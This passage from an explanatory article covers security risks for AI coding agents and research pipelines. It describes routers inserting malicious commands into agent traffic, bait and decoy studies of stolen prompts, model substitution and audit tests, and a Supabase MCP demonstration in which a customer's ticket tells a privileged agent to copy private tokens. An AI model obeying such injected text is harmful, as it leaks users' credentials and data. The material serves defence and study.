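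More cautious built-in modes blocked none either. In the version tested, Claude Code's planning mode relied on an instruction to the model to keep it read-only, but the router inserted its command after the model had answered. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out modes in which a person approves each step, so their result applies to agents working unattended. The user would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the agents' success rate on the tasks fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points.

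### How Liu and colleagues tested the routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent in a sandbox, which was isolated to keep malware from doing harm. The agent worked on tasks that required shell commands, package installations and file changes. It ran every command it received while the sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and new processes. A second agent then reviewed the suspicious cases.

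The team counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a command to run the attacker's code or install the attacker's package. They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys that protect little of value, so any later use of one shows that somebody read it along the way. The keys opened AWS accounts, and the team also planted the key to a wallet holding less than $50 in Ethereum.

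| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2%) |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.25%) |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.25%) |

Both routers in the second row also appear in the first. A tester who sent 20 trial requests would have approved both. One did not attack until after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking, and only on projects written in Rust or Go.

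The study found injection in 9 of 428 routers (2.1%). This figure can't be used to estimate the chance that OpenRouter tampers with a reply, because the team did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM and did not sample routers at random. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers were built from two open-source templates. Deliberate tampering is presumably rarer at a well-known company with large customers, which has more to lose. But such a company is also a more attractive target for a break-in, and the study has no data on that risk.

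Even for the market it sampled, the study gives only rough figures. One paid router in 28 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18% for the true share. The rates are also minimums, because a router may have had a trigger that the tests never set off, or may have copied a credential without using it. Routers also pass requests to one another, so the operator who used a planted key may not be the one who sold the access.

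### A leaked key and open decoys

An honest router operator can end up in the same market without knowing it. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people then ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 through it, and the traffic exposed more than seven working sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had taken the key.

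In the second experiment, the team set up decoy relay servers with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports over 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of the decoys then became links in other people's router chains and handled about 2 billion tokens. These decoys let the researchers see 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The sessions contained 99 different credentials. The researchers say they kept only summary data, with identifiers scrambled.

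In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), Codex was running commands without human approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have altered a command in any of these sessions and expected it to run, without needing a disguise or a trigger. This percentage can't be generalized to all Codex users, because people whose traffic ends up on a badly secured relay may also be less careful in other ways. But those people had chosen only the first router in the chain and could not have known that the decoys were part of it.

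### What the agent's side can check

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can set up without help from the router or the model host. A policy gate refuses any command that downloads from a domain or installs a package that is not on an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each command for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or long random-looking strings. An append-only log records every request and response so that an investigator can work out what passed through the router.

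| Defence | Altered command | Swapped package name | Attack behind a trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | Blocks 1% of harmless commands |
| Anomaly screening | 89% flagged | 50% flagged | 50.9% flagged | Flags 6.7% of harmless commands |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | About 1.26 KB per entry |

The perfect scores come from 1,000 artificial attacks that all broke the gate's rules. When the team simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and kept the malicious file on an approved domain, every attack got through. Screening also looks weaker when false alarms are limited to 1% of harmless commands, catching 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped package names.

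In tests by Fu and colleagues, a similar list of approved domains and packages stopped far fewer malicious actions, between 31% and 44%. The difference probably comes from the attacks they chose. A quarter of these inserted faulty code, and a list like this can miss an edit that makes a scoring script drop forty participants, because the edit need not mention any domain or package. Having a second model review each action stopped between 39% and 64% of malicious actions, even though the reviewer had its own direct connection to a model host. Between 9% and 53% of the actions it blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewing model and the type of attack.

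Human approval helps if the person reads the command, and a sandbox limits what a bad command can reach. The researcher could also drop the router and call the model host directly, but she would then need a separate account for each provider. Running her own router removes the outside operator, but the router still sits between the agent and the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any authenticated user of a lab's proxy make the proxy send its provider keys to a server the user chose.

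### What a signed response would add

Liu and colleagues propose that the model host sign each response with a private key that the router doesn't have. If the router then changed a command, the signature would no longer match. They compare this to DKIM, which email providers use to sign outgoing mail. They found no major provider that signs commands in a form the client can check.

Some providers already sign part of their models' output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls on running models, notes that Anthropic signs its models' recorded reasoning and that Google signs both reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. The provider's servers check these signatures when the text comes back with the next request. By then the agent has already run any command the router altered, and the router could restore the original text before forwarding it so that the check passes. EigenLabs'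 *Verify Signature* describes a smaller service, EigenAI, that signs the model name, prompt and output with a signature customers can check themselves.

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, sets out a fuller scheme. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that writes internet standards. In simplified form:

1. The agent makes up a random identifier and sends it with the request.
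2. The provider computes a digest, a short fingerprint, of the request it received.
3. The provider signs the exact bytes of its response together with the model's name, its own identity, the time, the identifier and the digest.
4. The agent looks up the provider's public key in a signed register and checks the signature.

The identifier stops a router from replaying an old response. If the router sends the host a different question and returns the validly signed answer, the digest exposes the substitution. Providers can also announce that they sign every response, so that an agent knows a missing signature is suspicious.

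The scheme is harder to use because many routers change messages for legitimate reasons. They add instructions or translate between formats, and either change alters the digest, so Flores has the agent report a mismatched digest without refusing the response. A router that translates the response would break the signature unless it also passed on the original. If the host streams its reply, the signature over the full text arrives last, so a careful agent has to wait for it before running anything.

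Signing protects the integrity of the reply but not secrecy, because the router has read the prompt before the host signs anything. It also requires providers to do extra work to benefit other companies' customers. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that any workable defence must give users, router operators and providers each a reason to adopt it. Xie and colleagues avoid needing the provider's help by running the router's forwarding code in a hardware-protected area that the operator can neither read nor alter. This added about six milliseconds per request in their tests.

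### A different model under the requested name

A valid signature proves only that the provider named a certain model, and a different model may have produced the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term model substitution for cases where a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The provider may do this to save money, since smaller models cost less to run, or to move requests away from an overloaded model. A router can do the same by forwarding the request to a cheaper model. Defences against altered commands don't apply here because substitution involves no malicious command.

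Researchers have already used services where this probably happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, often in countries the official provider doesn't serve, without disclosing where they send the requests. Among papers accepted at two major conferences in 2024, it found 92 whose published code called a language model through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

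The team then fingerprinted 24 endpoints (each a model as offered by one service) from three of the services, sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed and three more differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through all three shadow services.

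A low score shows that the service doesn't reproduce the official model, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the cause could be instability rather than substitution. A fingerprint that matches another model is stronger evidence of substitution, though still not proof. The team excluded routers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, so neither these figures nor the injection rates cover them.

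#### One statistical test, step by step

An auditor can do a stronger test when the model's weights are public, by running the model and comparing its outputs with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) took this approach. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, also allows for the many undocumented settings an honest provider may use.

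1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service and keeps the replies.
2. She runs the genuine model on her own machine and has it assign a probability to each token of each reply. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal.
3. For each reply, she adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total expected from the genuine model, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a reply has a total surprisal of 61 where the model would average 40, with a standard deviation of 6. Its score is z = (61 − 40)/6 = 3.5.
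4. She adjusts for the provider's settings. Honest providers choose different temperatures (the temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words), and these choices shift all the scores together. She tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, recalculates the scores each time, and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero.
5. She counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one honest reply in 740 would do so.
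6. She compares the count with a threshold. To set it, she has the genuine model generate replies under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and simulates many honest audits for each. She takes the count that 95% of the audits stay at or below, and uses the highest of these counts as the threshold.

The adjustment in step 4 works because a setting affects every reply, while a substitute model produces a few replies that stay odd at any temperature.

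The test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 ordinary endpoints presumed honest. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Two older methods, including the rank-based test, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where *API-TAIL* compared them. However, the comparison used the company's own adaptations of the older methods. *API-TAIL* also simulated the substitutions by mixing in replies from the substitutes, so the test has not yet detected substitution by an actual provider.

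The test has clear limits. In one setting, the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform, and the test never detected it at 10%, even with 400 requests. The test also can't check GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the auditor needs the weights. The company set aside ten endpoints for separate analysis because they ignored the requested temperature, added their own instructions or ran heavily compressed weights, so the low false-alarm rate may not hold for services like these. Both 2025 papers discuss how a provider that recognises an audit can evade it by sending those requests to the genuine model. Ordinary-looking prompts make this harder.

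#### What substitution does to a published result

The small model in the researcher's experiment runs in her own notebook, so no router can swap it. Suppose she adds a larger model through the router, to see whether it makes the same errors. If the genuine model scores a, the substitute scores b and the provider sends a randomly chosen share r of the requests to the substitute, her expected average score is (1 − r)a + rb.

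With the MedQA scores of 83.8% and 37%, swapping the model on a tenth of the requests would give a score of 79.1%. She would probably publish that figure without suspicion, since a different prompt could easily explain a gap of under five points. A safety study could be wrong in either direction, because Zhang and colleagues found that some shadow services gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

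Substitution that depends on load can also create a false effect. Suppose a researcher tests one wording of the questions on a quiet morning and another in the evening, when the provider swaps a quarter of the requests. The first wording would score 83.8% and the second 72.1%, although the genuine model handles both equally well. Asking more questions would only make the false difference look more certain. She can avoid this by mixing the two wordings in random order, so that any substitution affects both equally, but the scores would still come partly from a model she doesn't name.

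Zhang and colleagues recommend that papers state which endpoint produced their results and, where possible, verify it. Readers may still be unable to repeat the work, because four of the 17 shadow services had already shut down when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. A researcher could also save every raw reply with its date and route, and run a random sample of the questions through the official API before publishing.

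## A model host that reads the prompts: the Dragos experiment of 2026

Signed responses would stop a router from altering answers unnoticed, but the model host would still read every prompt. An intruder in the host's systems can read them too, and the customer won't notice because the answers arrive as usual. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to detect such intrusions from outside. HD Moore created the security testing toolkit Metasploit and is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts, each containing bait, to widely used AI services. They found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and zero data retention settings that had been ignored.

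### Different bait in every prompt

Liu and colleagues had already used canary credentials to catch routers that read traffic. Dragos worked on a much larger scale and made every piece of bait unique. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt carried a one-time web link, a fake login and a real AWS key to an empty account. The method works like this:

1. The team creates a link and a key that exist nowhere else, and records which prompt will carry them, to which model and by which route.
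2. It sends the prompt once.
3. It watches the web server behind the link and the AWS account behind the key. Both can record each visitor's internet address and the name that the visiting program gives for itself.
4. If someone opens the link or tries the key, the team looks up the prompt it came from.

A working AWS key is practically impossible to guess, so a login with one is strong evidence that somebody obtained the prompt. A visit to a link is weaker evidence, because a model with a browsing tool may fetch the page to answer the request, and a security scanner may check any address it comes across. A visit two seconds after the request could come from the browsing tool, but a visit three months later means that somebody kept the link.

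A hit identifies the route but not necessarily the company that leaked. Suppose a router passes a prompt to a host, which forwards it to a second host without telling anyone. Any of the three could have leaked it. Comparing routes narrows this down. If bait sent to the first host through two different routers leaks both times, and bait sent through the same routers to other hosts doesn't, the leak is probably at the first host or somewhere downstream of it.

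The comparison requires a map of where prompts go, and providers don't publish one. Under30CEO reports that the team worked out about 2,000 routes from nested error messages and image downloads. A nested error message shows one company's error inside another's, and a server that fetches an image for a prompt reveals its own address. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the team could not identify.

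#### What silence means

A route may leak even if nobody uses the bait. Let r be the share of prompts on the route that an outsider reads, and u the chance that the outsider uses the bait in a prompt they have read. If the prompts are independent, the chance that nobody uses the bait in any of n prompts is (1 − ru)ⁿ.

If the team had spread the two million prompts evenly over 2,000 routes, each route would have received about 1,000. An outsider who read one prompt in 100 and tried half the keys they found would escape notice only 0.7% of the time. One who read as many prompts but tried only one key in 100 would escape 90% of the time. A rival who reads prompts for research ideas has no reason to try any keys, so u is close to zero and no number of prompts would reveal the theft.

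The independence assumption also overstates the chance of detecting theft. In the largest breach that Dragos found, the thefts happened during a few short periods, and a tester who sent all her prompts at other times would have found nothing.

### Keys stolen from three hosts

The most serious finding was that attackers had taken data from three hosting providers. In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July and reports that none of the companies knew until Dragos told them.

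In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during those short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours they were trying some of the keys. They also looked for more credentials and tried to create their own users in the accounts. On 1 November they began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool that probes systems for weaknesses. The stolen keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, people were still using planted keys and links in the week before its report.

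The logins prove that the prompts reached someone who shouldn't have had them, and the attempts to add users make an innocent explanation very unlikely. Neither shows how the attackers got in. The pattern in October suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone copied live traffic rather than downloading an old archive, because an archive would probably have also contained bait from other days.

Dragos also concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests, because the hosts processed those requests alongside the bait. This is reasonable, since the attackers presumably didn't know which prompts were bait. But the experiment doesn't show how many customers were affected or who they were. It also doesn't give a rate of breaches among hosts, because three is a minimum, for the reasons just given, and we don't know how many separate companies were behind the 2,000 routes.

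The delay before the attackers tried the keys matters because a few hours would give someone who has just pasted a password into a chat time to change it. But she can't count on having that long, because a program can search stolen conversations for keys and try each one as soon as it finds it.

### Resellers that kept the prompts

On an inference marketplace, a customer asks for a model and the marketplace chooses a seller to supply it. Under30CEO notes that some marketplaces give the work to the lowest bidder. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging functions, without exploiting a flaw or bypassing any control.

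Logging is ordinary, since a company that runs a service often needs to see a failed request to fix the fault. The experiment can't establish why any given reseller turned its logs on, but Constantin reports that marketplace resellers were among those who used the planted secrets, which goes well beyond troubleshooting.

The harm to the researcher may be much the same whether a reseller or a thief has her unpublished idea, but the remedies differ. Better security at the reseller would not stop its own staff from reading prompts they can log, so she would have to avoid the reseller or withhold the text. The finding doesn't show how common the practice is, and it concerns sellers on a marketplace rather than every company that resells model access.

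### Zero data retention in practice

The third finding concerns prompts that companies should have deleted or never passed on. In examples Cybernews quotes from Dragos, prompts sent to US-based providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and someone opened unique links months after the only request that contained them. One link appeared in an internal company chat in China. Some of the affected prompts included a request for zero data retention.

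When a customer asks a router for zero data retention, the router should send her prompts only to endpoints it has listed as eligible. Eligibility rests on each provider's promise about what its servers store. The setting therefore changes where a prompt goes, but it can't delete anything from the provider's servers, and until somebody tests the provider, the customer has only the promise. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the promise means providers don't "routinely" store prompts and responses after processing them, which leaves room for exceptions.

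A link opened months later proves that a copy of it survived somewhere, but not that the host broke its promise, since an intruder might have copied the prompt on the day it arrived and opened the link later. The link that someone shared with colleagues in a company chat is harder to attribute to an intruder. It suggests that people at the company were looking through customers' prompts or a dataset made from them. One such link isn't enough to tell whether this was a habit or a single curious employee.

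Prompts can also reach another company by mistake. *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, an article on the Colombian technology site ENTER.CO, summarises a notice by the provider Novita about a routing error. From 28 May to 11 November, the error sent some requests for models by the Chinese developer MiniMax to MiniMax's own API instead of to Novita, the host the customers had chosen. Such an error could produce the pattern that Dragos saw in prompts sent to American providers, even if nobody intended to collect them.

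#### How much deletion helps

If a host keeps prompts for R days and an intruder has full access for B days, the intruder can read R + B days of prompts, or B days if the host actually applies zero data retention.

If the host keeps prompts for 30 days and removes the intruder after two, zero retention cuts the loss from 32 days of prompts to two. If the intruder stays for 120 days, zero retention cuts the loss only from 150 days to 120. The hosts that Dragos warned had not noticed their intruders, and one break-in had begun in mid-July, so a stay that long is plausible. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

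This is too pessimistic about thefts from storage, because a thief can't take a prompt from storage if the host never stored it. The provider Together AI reported that an AI coding agent had exposed one of the company's repository credentials on GitHub. According to ENTER.CO, an outsider used the credential to download stored samples of prompts from June and July, sent to the models MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

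### OpenRouter's response and the unnamed hosts

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November. The company says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers, notified all customers who might be affected, and withdrew zero data retention eligibility from 125 endpoints. It withdrew eligibility from some of these because researchers had flagged their providers, and from the rest as a precaution.

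OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the bait method to run the tests continuously, and it is checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties. An endpoint must pass validation before it becomes eligible again. Continuous testing should catch a host that leaks keys to thieves. It will be less effective against a host that reads prompts but leaves the keys alone, and a host that learned to recognise the test prompts could behave properly only when handling them.

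Press reports disagree about which companies OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita. The Chinese technology site IT之家 names the same three in *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, crediting the news site BleepingComputer. OpenRouter's announcement links to security notices from those companies but doesn't identify them as the ones it removed. Network Security Magazine states that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* found that OpenRouter still hadn't named them by 1 December.

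The three public notices describe different failures: Together reported a theft of stored samples, Phala a break-in at a server, and Novita its own routing error. According to ENTER.CO, a fourth provider, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests. OpenRouter notes that some affected providers have published nothing, so the notices cover only part of the problem, and treating them as a list of the guilty would be unfair to the companies that chose to publish.

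### How far this applies to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google

All three published notices come from companies that host models developed by others. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, and a router or marketplace can move requests among them by price. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to models they developed themselves, and a customer who buys directly from one of them avoids resellers and random allocation. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often companies like these three expose prompts. The results also don't show that they never do, because a careful intruder or a curious employee could read a prompt and leave the bait untouched.

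A large provider also has suppliers. In November 2025, a breach at Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for API customers, exposed some of those customers' account details but no prompts. TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional, here’s why I’m preparing* lists names, email addresses and browser details among the exposed information.

If the researcher had been one of those customers, the exposed data would have contained none of the seven assets in her table. The risk was that a criminal who knew her name, her address and that she pays for OpenAI's API could write a convincing email asking her to "confirm" her key. In the TechRadar article, a director at the password company LastPass expects a much larger breach at an AI company in time, because the data is so attractive. The forecast comes from someone who sells security products, but the reasoning is sound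 enough.

### Stored prompts and court orders

According to Cybernews, providers store prompts for operations, training, safety, abuse monitoring and other business purposes, and keep them for days, months or indefinitely. An AI safety researcher who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack writes the kind of prompt that abuse monitoring is designed to flag, so she should check whether her provider keeps flagged prompts longer than others.

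A court can also override a provider's stated retention period. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search for ChatGPT answers that reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally deleted API logs after 30 days, and chats within 30 days of a user removing them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

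The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, but the logs already saved under the order remained available for the case. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

OpenAI kept the conversations under a court order, without any break-in, and most of the people who wrote them had no connection with the lawsuit. Being forced to keep prompts is less serious than being forced to hand them over, and the preservation order alone did not entitle the newspaper to read them. But a later order could require OpenAI to hand over any prompts it still had. Removing names and addresses protects someone who asked for a recipe fairly well. It gives less protection to a dissident who describes her own arrest in an interview, and it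 does not keep a research idea secret.

The preservation order didn't apply to API customers with a zero data retention agreement, whose prompts OpenAI had not been storing, so there were no logs to preserve. Provided that the host keeps its promise, zero data retention gives good protection against a demand for old records, but it gives little protection against an intruder who watches live traffic.

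### The exposed set, with and without secrets

In the example pipeline, an intruder at the model host got one of the researcher's seven assets, the unpublished idea, as long as she sent only invented rows. When she pasted in the database password, the intruder got five. Even if she pastes nothing, if the agent opens the settings file to find out why a connection fails, the whole file becomes part of the conversation, and it also contains her router key.

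| Material in the conversation | What the host holds | What its credentials open | Assets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, draft and invented rows | The idea | Nothing | 1 of 7 |
| The same, plus 20 real responses | The idea and 20 people's answers | Nothing | 2 of 7 |
| The same, plus the database password | The above and one key | All 300 people's answers, the solutions and the scores | 5 of 7 |
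| The same, plus the whole settings file | The above and a second key | The above and her router credit | 6 of 7 |

Everything in the last row is exposed except the model weights, because the Google login that protects them is in her browser. The second row lists participant data as exposed, even though the intruder has only 20 of the 300 records, because she would still have to tell 20 people.

Spreading requests over several hosts, as Wehr and colleagues did, doesn't help much here, because a coding agent resends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose the router picks one of five hosts at random for each call, and one of the five has an intruder. Once the password is in the conversation, the chance that the compromised host never receives it over the next 20 calls is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the router had instead picked one host at random and used it for every call, the chance would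 have been 80%. Some routers keep a conversation on one host, but she would need to check or set this herself.

### Filters, direct contracts and self-hosted models

A secrets filter searches each prompt for text that looks like a credential and removes it. AWS keys and database connection strings have recognisable formats, so a simple filter catches many of them, but a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence has no fixed format. Network Security Magazine recommends filtering prompts before they leave the customer's systems, and warns that this won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. In the table, a perfect filter for credentials would move the researcher from the last row back to the second, but not to the first.

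A filter on her laptop keeps the password from every company on the route. If the host runs the filter instead, the password has already passed through the router and reached the host, so the filter can only keep it out of later steps, such as logging.

Even a filter that catches 95% of secrets has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of catching all ten different secrets that pass through a project. If it misses a password once, it will usually miss it every time the agent sends the conversation again. She could also put a canary credential in the settings file, as both Network Security Magazine and Under30CEO suggest. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes the same trap on decoy web servers, where an alert goes off if a thief takes a planted key from a settings file and uses it in AWS. If anyone uses hers, she knows that the file has leaked and that she should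 revoke the real keys next to it. Because the file also sits on her laptop, she couldn't tell from the alert which of the two places had leaked unless she planted a different canary in each.

According to Under30CEO, Dragos recommends contracting directly with a model provider for sensitive work. This removes the router and any reseller, so the customer has only one company's terms to read. Customers who stay with a router can at least choose the hosts themselves instead of accepting the default pool. The host can read just as much under either arrangement. A contract also doesn't prevent mistakes, as Novita's customers found, and the OpenAI order applied to people who had dealt with OpenAI directly.

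Running the model on the researcher's own machine removes the outside host, which could leak her stored prompts or be ordered by a court to hand them over. She would be limited to models whose weights are available, and her laptop has no suitable graphics processor. If she rented a machine, its operator might be able to read her prompts instead. A department server would avoid that.

In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, calls self-hosting "a false comfort" for anyone who thinks it solves the security problem, because it moves all responsibility for securing the server to the customer's staff. Lee has products to sell, but Zenity Labs, a security research group that watches attackers' traffic, describes the same difficulty. It observes that self-hosted model servers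 run on predictable ports, often don't require a login, and list their models to any visitor.

Attackers routinely look for such servers. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the title question repeatedly in the logs of decoy servers. Whoever sent it was checking for a model that would answer strangers, probably to use it for free. Such a visitor uses the department's computing time. If the server also keeps readable logs of its users' prompts, a more determined visitor may read the research ideas the department had hoped to keep from an outside host. A server that accepts connections only from the department's network, requires a login and deletes its logs would avoid most of this, although malware on the researcher's laptop could still connect to it as her.

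## The cloud database: what the agent's key opens

Keeping participant data out of the prompts does not protect the copy in the database. The researcher sets the rules that determine how much of the database each key can open.

Suppose she uses Supabase, a company that hosts Postgres databases and makes them reachable over the web. Supabase issues two kinds of key. The publishable key can sit in the code of a web page, where any visitor can copy it. The secret key belongs only on the owner's machines.

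### What each key returns

Web requests reach the database through PostgREST, which turns them into queries. According to its documentation, PostgREST connects through an account with very limited access and then switches to a role that fits the caller. That role's permissions in the database determine what the request can do. Supabase's *API keys* lists the publishable key's role as "anon", or "authenticated" if the caller has also signed in as a user, and the secret key's role as "service_role".

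Row-level security consists of database rules that decide, row by row, what each caller may read or change. Suppose participants can sign in to review their answers, and the response table has one row for each of the 300 participants. These lines switch on row-level security and add one rule:

```sql
alter table responses enable row level security;

create policy "participants see their own answers"
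on responses for select
to authenticated
using ( participant_id = (select auth.uid()) );
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the identifier of the signed-in caller. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a rule that uses this function to an extra WHERE clause on every query, so a request for the whole table returns only the rows that match.

| Caller | Row-level security | Rows returned from "responses" |
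|---|---|---|
| Publishable key, not signed in | On | 0 |
| Publishable key, signed in as a participant | On | 1 |
| Secret key | On | 300 |
| Publishable key, not signed in | Off | 300 |

The table assumes that each role has general permission to read the table, which Postgres checks first.

The rule covers only reading, so while row-level security is on, a caller with the publishable key can't add, change or delete rows until another rule allows it. No rule restricts the secret key, because its role has the BYPASSRLS attribute. The database password in her settings file usually gives just as much access, because it is the login for the tables' owner, and Postgres normally exempts owners from row rules.

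Her agent has to read all 300 responses to score them, so she would probably give it the secret key or the password. The rule then protects participants from each other but does not restrict the agent.

### Moltbook: a public key without row rules

The last row of the table describes what happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in January 2026. Its founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, from the security company Wiz, reports that Wiz researchers found a publishable Supabase key in the site's JavaScript within minutes. A site can safely publish such a key if it has set up row rules, but Moltbook had not. Fortune (2026) notes that anyone on the internet could therefore read and write the platform's core data without logging in.

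The exposed data included access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text, which exposed accounts outside Moltbook as well.

Moltbook closed the hole within three hours of Wiz's report, but it took four rounds of fixes. After the first two, outsiders could no longer read the most sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit any post on the site. Other agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted a prompt injection in a popular one. Wiz then found three more exposed tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. Wiz also pointed out that the open write access cast doubt on all the site's posts, votes and scores from that period.

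If the researcher's agent builds a survey page for her, it could easily make the same mistake. She can check by trying to read, add, change and delete rows in every table using only the publishable key. An empty reply is reassuring only if she knows that the table contains rows.

### The Supabase demonstration: text that directs a privileged agent

Row rules were in place in a demonstration that the company General Analysis published in 2025, but the data leaked anyway. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, recounts how it worked. A developer connects Cursor, the AI code editor, to a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which an agent calls outside tools. The database belongs to a customer support system with three kinds of user, which Pomerium, a security company, sets out:

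- A customer can create a support ticket and write messages in it.
- A support worker can read and answer tickets but can't open sensitive tables.
- The developer's agent connects as "service_role" and can run any query on any table.

The attacker is a customer who writes a ticket instructing the agent to read a private table called "integration_tokens" and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the instruction and may carry it out. If it does, the attacker can open the ticket and read the tokens.

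This is a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The database correctly let the agent read the tokens and the customer read the ticket. Neither check could detect that the customer had chosen what the agent would copy.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the agent in the demonstration had higher privileges. That is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who has given an agent those privileges. The company also said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It had tried adding warnings to query results and using classifiers to spot dangerous text, and found that these reduced the risk but did not remove it.

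The researcher's survey could fail in the same way. A participant might write an instruction in the free-text box telling the agent to copy all the solutions into that participant's row. If the agent did so with the secret key, the participant could sign in and read them, because the rule above allows participants to read their own rows.

A read-only connection would stop the agent from writing the solutions into the row. Supabase's current MCP server has a read-only mode, which runs queries as a Postgres user without write access. Enforcing the limit in the database is better than enforcing it in the tool, as Datadog Security Labs showed when it found a flaw that let a caller run any SQL command through Anthropic's supposedly read-only reference MCP server for Postgres. Supabase's server can also limit an agent to one project. Without that setting, the agent can reach every project in the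 organisation.

Read-only access still lets the agent read too much, and a coding agent with a shell can send data out without writing to the database. Supabase therefore recommends connecting agents only to development copies or anonymised data. The researcher can do this for most of her work. The agent can write the scoring script using invented rows, and she can run the finished script on the real data herself.

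### Removing the choice from the agent

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, propose a way to limit what a confused agent can ask for. They studied hotel management software run by the company that employs several of them. Many hotels share the software's database tables. Usually, a program sends a hotel number with each request, and the server checks that the user has access to that hotel. This works when fixed code chooses the number, but when a model chooses it, any text the model has read can influence the choice. If the user has access to three hotels, the check passes for all three, even if the task concerns only one.

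The usual remedies for a confused deputy require the program to track whose authority it is using. Baig and colleagues argue that a language model can't do this reliably, for the same reason it is open to prompt injection. Testing doesn't solve the problem either, since a model that behaves well in a hundred trials may misbehave in the next.

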